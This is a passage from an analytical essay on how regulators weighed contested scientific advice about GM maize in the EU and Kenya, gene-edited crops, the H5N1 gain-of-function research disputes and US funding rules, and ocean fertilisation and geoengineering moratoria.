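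The Commission then paid for a larger experiment. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, fed NK603 to rats for two years, using 50 rats of each sex per group and a strain less prone to tumours. They found no harm that they attributed to the maize. Males fed the most sprayed maize died at a significantly higher rate than the control males, and pituitary tumours killed 17 of them compared with 12 controls. The researchers attributed this to weight gain, because these males had become heavier and about the same proportion of both groups had the tumours. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but females on the same diet died less often than their controls, which also makes it unlikely that the diet was poisonous. CRIIGEN, a campaigning research group to which some of Séralini's team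 belonged, dismissed this and two other publicly funded studies as having different aims and methods.

EU regulators did not withdraw the maize. Since 2013 they have required a 90-day feeding study for each new GM crop, although some scientists consider it unnecessary. Séralini had more influence in Kenya, where the cabinet cited his findings when it banned GM imports in November 2012. The ban covered all GM food, though he had tested only one variety. A government task force completed a review in 2014, but the government kept the report secret.

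Kenya's cabinet lifted the ban in 2022, and opponents went to court (Kenya Court of Appeal, 2025). In March 2025 the appeal judges barred officials from taking further steps to carry out the 2022 decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper Africa. By September 2026 a drought had left Kenya needing to import about two million of the four million tonnes of maize it uses in a year. In allAfrica's *Drought-Hit Kenya Should Lift Ban On GMO Maize Imports* (2026), Wandile Sihlobo warned that the country might be unable to buy from South Africa because of the ban. A restriction that began with a weak study was still making food harder to import fourteen years later. Kenya might have avoided this if the original decision had set a date for reviewing the evidence.

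### The law on new genomic techniques

The EU has since relaxed its rules for plants made with newer methods, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which can change DNA at a chosen place. According to the European Commission, Regulation 2026/1388 entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The regulation covers targeted changes to a plant's own DNA and insertions of DNA from plants that breeders could cross with it. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to EU rules on GMOs in three decades.

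The Commission's 2023 proposal divided the plants into two categories. A plant in category 1 could have no more than 20 genetic changes of specified types, and regulators would treat it much like a conventionally bred plant once they had verified its status. All other plants would be in category 2 and stay largely under the GMO rules. Under the final law, governments may ban the growing of category 2 plants, as ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* notes. That power does not cover category 1 plants, so the scientific criteria for category 1 also determine which plants a government can ban.

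The French agency ANSES objected to those criteria in *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023). It pointed out that the proposal did not define a conventional plant, although the criteria depended on comparison with one. It also wanted the permitted number of changes to depend on the size of a plant's genome, and said that nobody could rule out risks to health and the environment from altered plant functions. In its full opinion, ANSES (2024) called the limit on the number of changes "insufficiently justified" and objected to letting developers delete or reverse stretches of DNA of any length. Environmental agencies in Germany and Austria had raised similar concerns about risk.

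The European Parliament asked EFSA to respond. Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, agreed that the law should define a "targeted site" more clearly and that the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. But they said this is equally true of conventional breeding, which includes exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. They wrote that spontaneous mutation alone gives each new maize plant 20 to 30 changes and that radiation and chemicals cause 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. They found no extra hazards from the new techniques.

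The figure of 20 to 30 is less certain than it looks. Mullins and colleagues give a mutation rate of between one in 100 million and one in 10 billion, apparently per DNA letter per generation. A maize genome has about 2.3 billion letters, so the higher rate gives about 23 mutations and the lower rate fewer than one. Plants with smaller genomes would have fewer, which supports the French request for a limit that varies with genome size. The comparison with plants mutated by radiation or chemicals is stronger, because the EU has long exempted those plants from its GMO controls and even the low estimate gives them many more than 20 changes.

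The agencies were also partly answering different questions. EFSA compared the number and type of changes, while ANSES was concerned about their effects. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding* similarly argues that the position of a change in the genome matters at least as much as its size. Twenty changes chosen by a developer could alter a plant more than thousands of random ones, most of which do nothing. A count of mutations therefore cannot show that an edited plant is safe, although this does not mean the plant is dangerous. EFSA accepted that the criteria do not measure risk and described the limit of 20 as "a risk management decision", though a cautious one. In October 2024, it repeated to members of the European Parliament that category 1 plants pose no additional risks, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA maintains its position that there are no risks* (2024).

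Parliament approved the law in June 2026. The campaign group GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia has since challenged the law before the Court of Justice, and that a German association of organic plant breeders and others have brought a separate case in the EU's General Court. If the judges follow the approach in the antibiotics cases, they will ask only whether the legislators could reasonably have relied on EFSA.

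### National vetoes and scientific judgment

National vetoes have a reasonable defence. A central committee may overlook local conditions, and it relies heavily on studies paid for by the applicant. Its members may share assumptions that outsiders would question. How much risk to accept is a political decision, as the EU's court said about antibiotics in animal feed, and an elected government has a better claim to make it than a scientific committee. If governments could never act against the committee, a dissenting scientist would have to persuade the committee members who had already disagreed.

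A veto works equally well for a good argument and a bad one. EFSA's reviews of the Austrian and Hungarian evidence made no difference to the Council's vote in 2009, and stronger evidence might not have made much either. Governments with this power have little reason to find out whether their scientists are right, and may come to value them for supplying objections. In Kenya, people who had to buy maize bore the costs of the ban long after other researchers had tested the finding behind it.

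ANSES had no veto over the 2026 law, but its objections received a detailed public reply, and EFSA conceded some of them. Austria kept its ban, but this did not resolve any questions about insects. For a minority scientific view, a right to a reasoned answer seems more useful than a government's right to refuse, at least where the danger is not urgent. A government's refusal mainly protects its citizens' preferences about food and farming. Those preferences deserve protection too, but they do not depend on the minority being right.

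A national veto over maize also has the advantage of leaving other countries free to plant it. Spanish farmers have grown MON 810 for more than 20 years, so scientists can check the Austrian warnings against what has happened in Spanish fields. Maize rarely survives in the wild in Europe, so a country that refuses it can largely keep it out. A national veto could not protect a country from an engineered insect or microbe that spread across borders. If only that country's scientists saw the danger, it would need a way to stop the release elsewhere.

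## Gain-of-function research: judging experts who have a stake

When a country hosts gain-of-function research, people everywhere depend on its officials to judge the danger correctly. Those officials can ask the virologists who do the work, but the virologists may lose their grants if they report a high risk. The officials can instead ask outsiders, who usually have to reason from general accident statistics.

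In the beef hormones dispute, the WTO's judges could object to advisers who had a stake in defending their own committee's work, but American officials could not easily do without the virologists, because hardly anyone else could tell them what the experiments involved.

### The two bird flu papers

In late 2011 US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. More than half of the few people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus did not pass from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human influenza. The NIH had funded both studies, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, and NIH staff ran the board.

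The board could advise the journals but had no power to stop them. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that its members first recommended publishing the papers without "certain details" that could help people with malevolent intent. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, they changed their minds and voted for full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The six dissenters were still not satisfied that publishing all of Fouchier's details was safe, but both papers appeared in full that year.

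One problem was that the board had learned how dangerous the virus was from the people who made it. Fouchier had earlier called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By the time of the second vote he was saying that it spread less readily than seasonal flu and had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Imperiale, a board member, complained in *Science* that "We were led to believe by the paper that aerosol transmission is also lethal." The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, who quote these remarks in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), suspect that the later account was meant to make the work look safer. The revised paper may simply have been clearer. But scientists have some reason to stress how alarming a result is when writing for a leading journal, and to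 play it down when a regulator is reading.

Michael Osterholm, another member, complained about the March meeting in a letter to the NIH that soon became public. He thought officials had arranged the agenda to favour publication, and he objected that the outside experts who briefed the board did the same kind of research themselves.

Meanwhile Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had announced a voluntary moratorium on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They meant it to last 60 days, but it lasted a year, until the same 39 scientists and one more declared it over. As at Asilomar, the researchers who wanted to do the work decided when it was safe to resume.

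In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, required its own officials to review certain H5N1 projects before the NIH could fund them. Epstein says this higher level of review was intended to reduce conflicts of interest at the NIH. A project also had to meet seven conditions. The first, which Epstein calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Studying a virus that would never arise in nature does little to prepare anyone for a natural pandemic, and the only likely way such a virus could cause a pandemic is by escaping from the laboratory.

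### Two groups of scientists and a funding pause

In 2014 American government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more transmissible, but they suggested that the country's leading laboratories might also mishandle a more dangerous pathogen.

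On 14 July a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, issued a statement drafted at Harvard. They cited the lapses as a reminder of the "fallibility" of even the most secure laboratories (RT Magazine, *Scientists call for limit on creating dangerous pathogens*). They wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. A second group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. They added that its results are often unexpected, so "risk-benefit analyses are difficult to assess accurately".

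Both groups were full of qualified and respected scientists, so regulators could not choose between them by credentials. The groups also drew opposite conclusions from the lack of a good risk estimate. The Cambridge group thought the research should stop until there was one, while Scientists for Science thought the research should not depend on an estimate that was difficult to make.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would stop funding new projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked already funded researchers to pause such work voluntarily. The NIH had 18 projects that might meet the description. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The pause was to last until the government had consulted widely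 and adopted a new policy. HHS took more than three years to do this.

Epstein describes the pause as a response to the accidents. The government did not have to decide which group was right, or show that anyone was in danger, because it was acting as a funder. OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could tell companies to cut benzene levels, whereas the NIH could stop paying. But the pause did not bind anyone working with private or foreign money.

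### The odds of an accidental pandemic

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, then offered a rough version of the calculation that the Cambridge group wanted. It combines the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected with the chance that the infection spreads around the world.

For the first step they used American accident reports from 2004 to 2010. Workers in high-containment laboratories had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year), or about 0.2 percent a year. For the second they used computer models, which put the chance of global spread at between 5 and 60 percent. The product is:

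0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent per laboratory-year

0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 0.1 percent per laboratory-year

A different set of records from the NIH's own infectious disease laboratories showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year. That rate gives a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of a pandemic for each worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also estimated how many people would die. They assumed that 24 to 38 percent of the world's roughly 7 billion people would be infected, as in past influenza pandemics, and that between 1 and 60 percent of those infected would die. This gives roughly 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper originally gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which they later corrected.

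Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports and reached a very different answer for his own laboratory. He pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he took the rate as less than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He then reduced it for his laboratory's safeguards:

1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 = about 1 in 10 million per worker-year

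The 0.1 accounts for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, the 0.35 for vaccination, and the 0.2 for antiviral drugs. For the chance of onward spread, Fouchier started with the same 5 to 60 percent. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the laboratory would quarantine the worker, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets should spread less well among people. The result is at most 3 in 100,000. On these figures, with ten people allowed into the laboratory, an infection would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this risk negligible, noting that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

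The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million per laboratory-year. If ten laboratories did this work for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a 1 to 10 percent chance of causing a pandemic, while Fouchier's imply a chance of less than one in 300 million. The table divides the gap among the changes Fouchier made.

| Change | Lowers the estimate by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
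| Count only infections with viruses (none, taken as fewer than one) instead of all four | 4 | Accident reports |
| Count ten people with access instead of the average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 | Accident reports and staff numbers |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Studies of seasonal flu vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of the drugs |
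| Vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Assumption drawing on clinical and animal studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| Ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumption, partly from ferret experiments |

The first five changes make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread 20,000 times less likely. Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, together account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the two sides would still differ by a factor of about 400, which is a lot, but a regulator could investigate most of the remaining difference.

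In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 "arbitrary" and made more specific criticisms. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, hardly better than the original 4. Many of the workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the risk estimate again for these measures counts them twice. Based on clinical studies, Lipsitch and Inglesby thought vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. In the recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had sent dangerous material to other laboratories believing it was harmless. Fouchier's cabinets and quarantine rules could not protect people in a building where no one knew the virus was present.

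I find that the safeguards' dependence on one another matters most.

 

Treatment and quarantine work only if somebody notices the infection, and Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a simulation that put the chance of missing it at around 5 to 15 percent. If one infection in 20 goes unnoticed, treatment and quarantine together cannot cut the chance of spread by much more than a factor of 20, however well they work in the other 19. Replacing Fouchier's factor of 10,000 with 20 changes the estimate from once in 33 billion years to once in about 66 million years. Any chance of a mislabelled sample would raise the risk further.

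Fouchier's criticism of the original estimate also has some merit. Accident rates from laboratories handling all sorts of bacteria may be a poor guide to the risk at a purpose-built influenza laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby conceded that extra precautions could make their figures too high. Fouchier also noted that natural influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, which is roughly a 3 percent chance each year. That is 30 to 300 times Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for one laboratory. But the danger of natural pandemics justifies adding to it only if the research helps to prevent them.

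Fouchier's argument about ferrets also weakens his case for the experiments' benefits. If viruses adapted to ferrets spread poorly in people, the experiments are safer, but they also reveal less about which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave the example of ferret experiments that produce a virus dangerous to humans only a quarter of the time. The risk would fall by three-quarters but still be very high, and health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

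Fouchier declared at the end of his letter that he worked in the field, had EU and NIH funding for it, and was an inventor on a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no comparable stake in the experiments, though they had taken a public position against them and wanted funders to consider spending the money on other research. A regulator can use Fouchier's evidence without accepting his conclusion. He was the best source on who had access to his laboratory, what cabinets it used and how well the staff had responded to the vaccine, and inspectors could check all of that. His stake matters more for the factors of 10 and 100, which were his own judgments and which nobody could check.

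### The commissioned assessment

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people "without a clear personal stake in the outcome" to direct the official assessment. The government hired Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered its final report in April 2016. Gryphon could estimate relative risks, such as how much worse an outbreak might be if an altered virus escaped instead of its natural parent. It could not reliably estimate the absolute probability of an accident, largely because nobody had good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. It was less precise about theft and deliberate misuse, and it described the benefits in words rather than numbers.

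An assessor with no stake therefore did not settle the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. An independent assessor can avoid choosing a factor of 100 because it is convenient, but the data were still missing. The Cambridge group had asked for a quantitative assessment before the work resumed, but the government had to decide without the most important number.

In May 2016, the biosecurity board recommended extra review for any project "reasonably anticipated" to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the researchers started with. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. Epstein answers that the only alternative is to "unreasonably anticipate" the result. His point is sound, but under this wording an expert's forecast triggers the review, and the applicant is usually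 the expert best placed to make that forecast.

### The 2017 and 2024 policies

The White House adopted most of the board's approach in January 2017, and HHS put it into practice that December, ending the pause for its own agencies. Under the new rules, HHS officials reviewed projects likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" and weighed the risks against the benefits. The White House exempted surveillance and vaccine production, although the board had said only that such work would not usually need review. The White House guidance also listed principles that a project should satisfy, but HHS softened this by requiring its officials only to "consider" them.

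Over the next seven years HHS reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Epstein offers two explanations and finds neither reassuring. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition, or most of the relevant research was not being reviewed.

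The reviewers saw so few projects partly because the NIH decided which ones to send them. The best-known dispute was over a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 rules applied to it, but told the researchers to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul said that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul was using the term to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci was using it to mean research that needed HHS review, which his own agency had decided this project did not need.

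According to Epstein, the NIH was within its rights, because applying the definition required subjective judgment. That subjectivity is a reason for someone other than the NIH to apply it. HHS had moved the review above the funding agency to avoid a conflict of interest, but the agency could still bypass the review by deciding that a project did not meet the definition.

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced wider rules for risky pathogen research, prompted by the pandemic and by concern about the Wuhan studies. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that they covered more experiments than before but fewer than an earlier proposal. In the New York Times, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the rules an "A minus" but was disappointed that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Epstein objects that the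 rules dropped the No Blue Sky principle. They still required the benefits to justify the risk, but officials could in theory have approved building a virus that would otherwise never have threatened anyone. Funding agencies also kept the power to decide which projects needed higher review.

### The 2025 order and the ban on federal funding

The 2024 rules were due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, suspended potentially dangerous projects elsewhere and called for a new policy within months. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the NIH suspended funding for 40 projects in July. Even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list,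 which included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed the research, accused the NIH officials in charge of virology of having "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their projects. The NIH said it strongly supported the order.

The White House released the new policy on 28 July 2026, more than ten months late. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the federal government may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and that could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

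1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable or transmissible
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research that "could potentially" have one of these outcomes counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund it only after a review to make sure it stays out of the prohibited category.

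The applicant makes the first classification and must attest to it in writing. If the project might qualify, a committee of at least five experts at the applicant's institution helps analyse the risks and benefits. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks the classification. Projects that might qualify then go to a single national review board, which makes a recommendation to the agency.

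Applicants have a reason to say that their work does not qualify, since a positive answer means more paperwork and a review that may take 90 days. To counter this, the national board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. Researchers and institutions that break the rules may lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Both measures improve on the 2017 system, in which a project that the NIH did not refer was unlikely to receive a second look.

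The drafters also defined how likely an outcome must be. Research has the potential for a dangerous result if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that result with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This definition is unusually explicit about whose risk judgment matters, but it gives no number, and the people with the most relevant expertise will often be virologists who do similar work. Because experts must "generally" expect the result, a minority estimate would carry little weight. If officials had applied this test to Fouchier's laboratory in 2015, he and Lipsitch would probably have disagreed about whether a pandemic was non-trivially likely or highly unlikely.

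### What independent review means

The policy calls the national board an "independent third-party review body". Its members will be government officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The board must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But the policy does not define a conflict, and the agencies that fund the research will set up the board. Depending on how strict the definition is, the board could exclude most virologists with NIH grants or admit an applicant's close collaborators.

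*Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, sets a higher standard for independence. It proposes an agency separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research, like those the United States has for nuclear power and air travel. Britschgi points out that Congress would have to create it. The 2026 board is independent of the applicant and the applicant's institution, but less clearly independent of the government that pays for the work. The funding agency also makes the final decision on each grant.

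The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected the day after the release. ASM (2026) called the definitions broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

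ASM represents scientists whose grants are at risk, but anyone can check its complaint about the definitions against the text. In 2017 a project needed extra review only if it was likely to produce a pathogen capable of spreading widely and causing serious disease in people. The 2026 definition also covers threats to animals, plants and the economy, including trade losses in an important farm commodity. Dangerous work also differs from potentially dangerous work only in degree, because it must pose a "substantial risk" of an outcome rather than just the possibility of one.

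Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for years, made much the same criticism. He said officials could implement the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. When people with opposite interests make the same criticism, a regulator has less reason to attribute it to self-interest. ASM's prediction about preparedness is harder to accept on ASM's word alone, because it depends on the benefits of the research, which Gryphon could not quantify either.

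The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the national board and 120 days to issue detailed guidance, so both deadlines fell in the autumn of 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that flagged projects would stay suspended until the board and the guidance were in place.

### Evidence, accidents and elections

New evidence started the dispute in 2011, when researchers first showed that H5N1 could spread through the air between mammals. New evidence has had less influence on the restrictions since then. The accident data behind the 2014 estimates were already several years old when the government paused funding, and Gryphon's report did not resolve the disagreement about absolute risk.

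Accidents mattered more, though mainly as reminders of what could go wrong. The lapses of 2014 prompted the pause, although none involved gain-of-function research. They added little to the statistics, which include infections but not near misses. Covid-19 had a larger effect. The possibility of an accident was enough to bring about the 2024 rules, although Epstein notes that there is still no definitive evidence of whether the virus came from an animal market or a laboratory.

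Better accident records might eventually narrow the gap between the estimates. Fouchier and his critics disagreed partly because the existing reports did not separate laboratories by containment level. Draft rules that the NIH (2026) published in August would require laboratories to report any incident at the two highest containment levels, including potential exposures, and would cover natural as well as engineered pathogens. Turning those reports into a risk estimate would also require records of how many hours people work with each kind of pathogen.

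The change of government in 2025 best explains the move from review to prohibition. Jay Bhattacharya, the new NIH director, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the new health secretary, had both criticised gain-of-function research and blamed it for Covid-19. In his statement on the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya presented the ban as fulfilling a pledge from his confirmation hearing. Restrictions had been tightening before he took office, so the election was not the only cause. But the ban came after voters replaced the old officials with people who already believed the risk was higher, not after a new estimate persuaded the old officials. Another government could therefore reverse the ban without any new evidence about laboratory accidents.

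## Geoengineering: restraint without an agreed risk estimate

Fouchier and his critics could compare their rival estimates, but governments that restricted geoengineering had no accepted probability that fertilising the ocean or dimming sunlight would do serious harm. Their scientific advisers mostly told them that too little was known. People also disagreed about whose opinion should count, and whether those who knew nothing about plankton or aerosols had a right to refuse an experiment.

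### Iron in the ocean

In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly because the water contains little iron. Adding iron produces a bloom that absorbs carbon dioxide, and some of the carbon sinks when the plankton die. In 2007 an American company, Planktos, planned to spread iron near the Galápagos Islands and sell credits for the carbon it expected to remove.

The plan came before the governments that belong to the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996, two treaties on dumping waste at sea. *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*, from the International Maritime Organization (the UN shipping agency), recounts that the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation body IUCN submitted papers about Planktos to the treaties' scientific groups. In June 2007 these groups issued a "Statement of Concern", saying that scientists knew too little about how well iron fertilisation works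 and how it affects the environment to justify large operations. In November the governments endorsed the statement and urged "utmost caution".

A resolution in October 2008 went further. The parties agreed that no one should be allowed to fertilise the ocean except for legitimate scientific research. They promised to review the resolution as new scientific information appeared, but did not say what finding would justify lifting the restriction. In 2010 they adopted a framework for deciding which projects counted as research.

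The 2008 resolution was not binding. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation put a reported 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the sea off western Canada. The parties responded with a statement of "grave concern", according to Marine Link, and a year later they adopted a binding rule.

### The 2013 amendment

Under the London Protocol's *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013), a government may permit ocean fertilisation only if an assessment finds that it is legitimate research. Commercial fertilisation would remain prohibited until the parties changed the annex that lists it. The parties adopted the amendment without an estimate of the danger. They cited the UN climate panel's scientific work, which was still under way, and "ongoing concerns" expressed by several UN bodies.

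Under the amendment, a project "shall not be considered further" if there is not enough information to determine its likely effects. At least for listed activities, this puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as OSHA had tried to do with benzene.

Under the amendment, economic interests must also not influence the design, conduct or outcome of an experiment, and nobody should gain financially from it directly. But researchers may accept payment for their services and may profit later from patents. Under a rule like this, neither Fouchier's patent nor his dependence on grants would have disqualified him. A company that sold carbon credits from its own experiment would probably be disqualified. The parties have not yet agreed how far the rule reaches. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, issued after their 2025 meeting, lists "coming to a common interpretation" of it among the tasks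 for the following year.

The drafters were less demanding about outside advice. Governments "should consider" any advice from independent international experts, and countries that a project might affect can seek such advice themselves. Governments should also seek consent from all countries with jurisdiction or interests in the affected region, but they do not have to obtain it, so a government could issue the permit despite a neighbour's objection.

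The amendment is not yet in force because two-thirds of the protocol's 55 parties, or 37, must ratify it. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) counted six ratifications in January 2025. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* lists nine acceptances as of 2025: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Until the amendment enters into force, the non-binding resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply.

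Under the amendment, listing a technique in the annex prohibits it unless its entry allows governments to permit it. Ocean fertilisation is the only technique listed so far, and the ban would not cover any other method, however dangerous, until the parties added it. The same IMO page describes the annex almost the other way round, as a "positive list" of permitted methods, of which only those proven safe may proceed.

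The parties have dealt with newer methods through statements instead. In 2023 they said that four more techniques could cause widespread, long-lasting or severe harm, and that activities other than legitimate research "should be deferred", according to IMO's *LC 45 LP 18*. The techniques include adding alkaline material to seawater and sinking seaweed or crop waste. In 2025, eighteen years after Planktos, the parties considered a report by a UN-sponsored group of marine scientists, which still found "significant knowledge gaps" about removing carbon dioxide in the ocean and called for further legitimate research.

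### The biodiversity convention

Nearly every country except the United States belongs to the Convention on Biological Diversity. In May 2008, five months before the London resolution, its members asked governments to stop ocean fertilisation until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small studies in coastal waters.

Oceanographers objected to the decision. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's consultative group (2008), which advises UNESCO's ocean science body, wrote that it placed "unnecessary and undue restriction on legitimate scientific activities". The group saw no scientific reason for the coastal limit, since the most useful experiments had taken place in the open ocean, where a lack of iron limits plankton growth. The biodiversity delegates had legitimate authority to be cautious, but they tried to specify where experiments should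 happen without knowing enough to do so. The London parties left the coastal limit out of their resolution that October.

In 2010 the biodiversity convention extended its restriction to all climate-related geoengineering. *Convention on Biological Diversity Subsidiary Group Recommends Geoengineering Moratorium* (2010) reproduces the draft that the convention's scientific body had recommended in May. That body consists of government representatives, unlike EFSA's independent panels. The draft had no exception for research and was still in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on.

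The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* gives the final wording. It invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an "adequate scientific basis" to justify it and "appropriate consideration" has been given to the risks for the environment and the social, economic and cultural effects. The restriction applies in the absence of effective global regulation, so a treaty might also end it. The parties did not say who would decide when the science was adequate.

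The parties exempted small-scale research in a "controlled setting", provided that researchers need specific data and first assess the possible environmental effects thoroughly. The exemption matters because a ban on all research could keep the scientific basis permanently inadequate. But the parties did not define a controlled setting. A sealed laboratory clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether releasing a few kilograms of powder from a balloon would.

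The parties had no full scientific review when they adopted the restriction in 2010. In the same decision, they asked the convention's staff to compile the scientific literature and the "views and experiences of indigenous and local communities". After receiving the results in 2012, they noted that no single approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that large gaps remained in knowledge of the effects on biodiversity. They then reaffirmed the restriction. The review therefore supported a measure they had already adopted, though in principle it could have undermined it.

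A later decision, quoted in InforMEA's *climate related geoengineering*, notes that "very few Parties" reported what they had done to comply with the restriction. In 2024 the members urged one another to implement it. According to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), Pacific island countries had proposed a sentence saying that geoengineering "could result in serious and irreversible impacts", and Saudi Arabia alone blocked it. ETC Group campaigns against geoengineering, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, the members agreed on the restriction without agreeing on this statement of the risk.

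The decision only invites governments to consider guidance, but campaigners call it a moratorium. In November 2026 HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition of civil society and Indigenous groups, asked governments at the UN climate talks to uphold the "de facto moratorium". Though weak, the decision can help a government that wants to act. In January 2023 Mexico said it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, had released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide from Baja California. Mexican officials cited the convention and complained that nobody had asked for their consent.

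### The SCoPEx balloon

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Solar geoengineers would do the same deliberately, with sulphur or another material. Computer models can estimate the cooling, but they depend on assumptions about how particles clump, spread and react with ozone.

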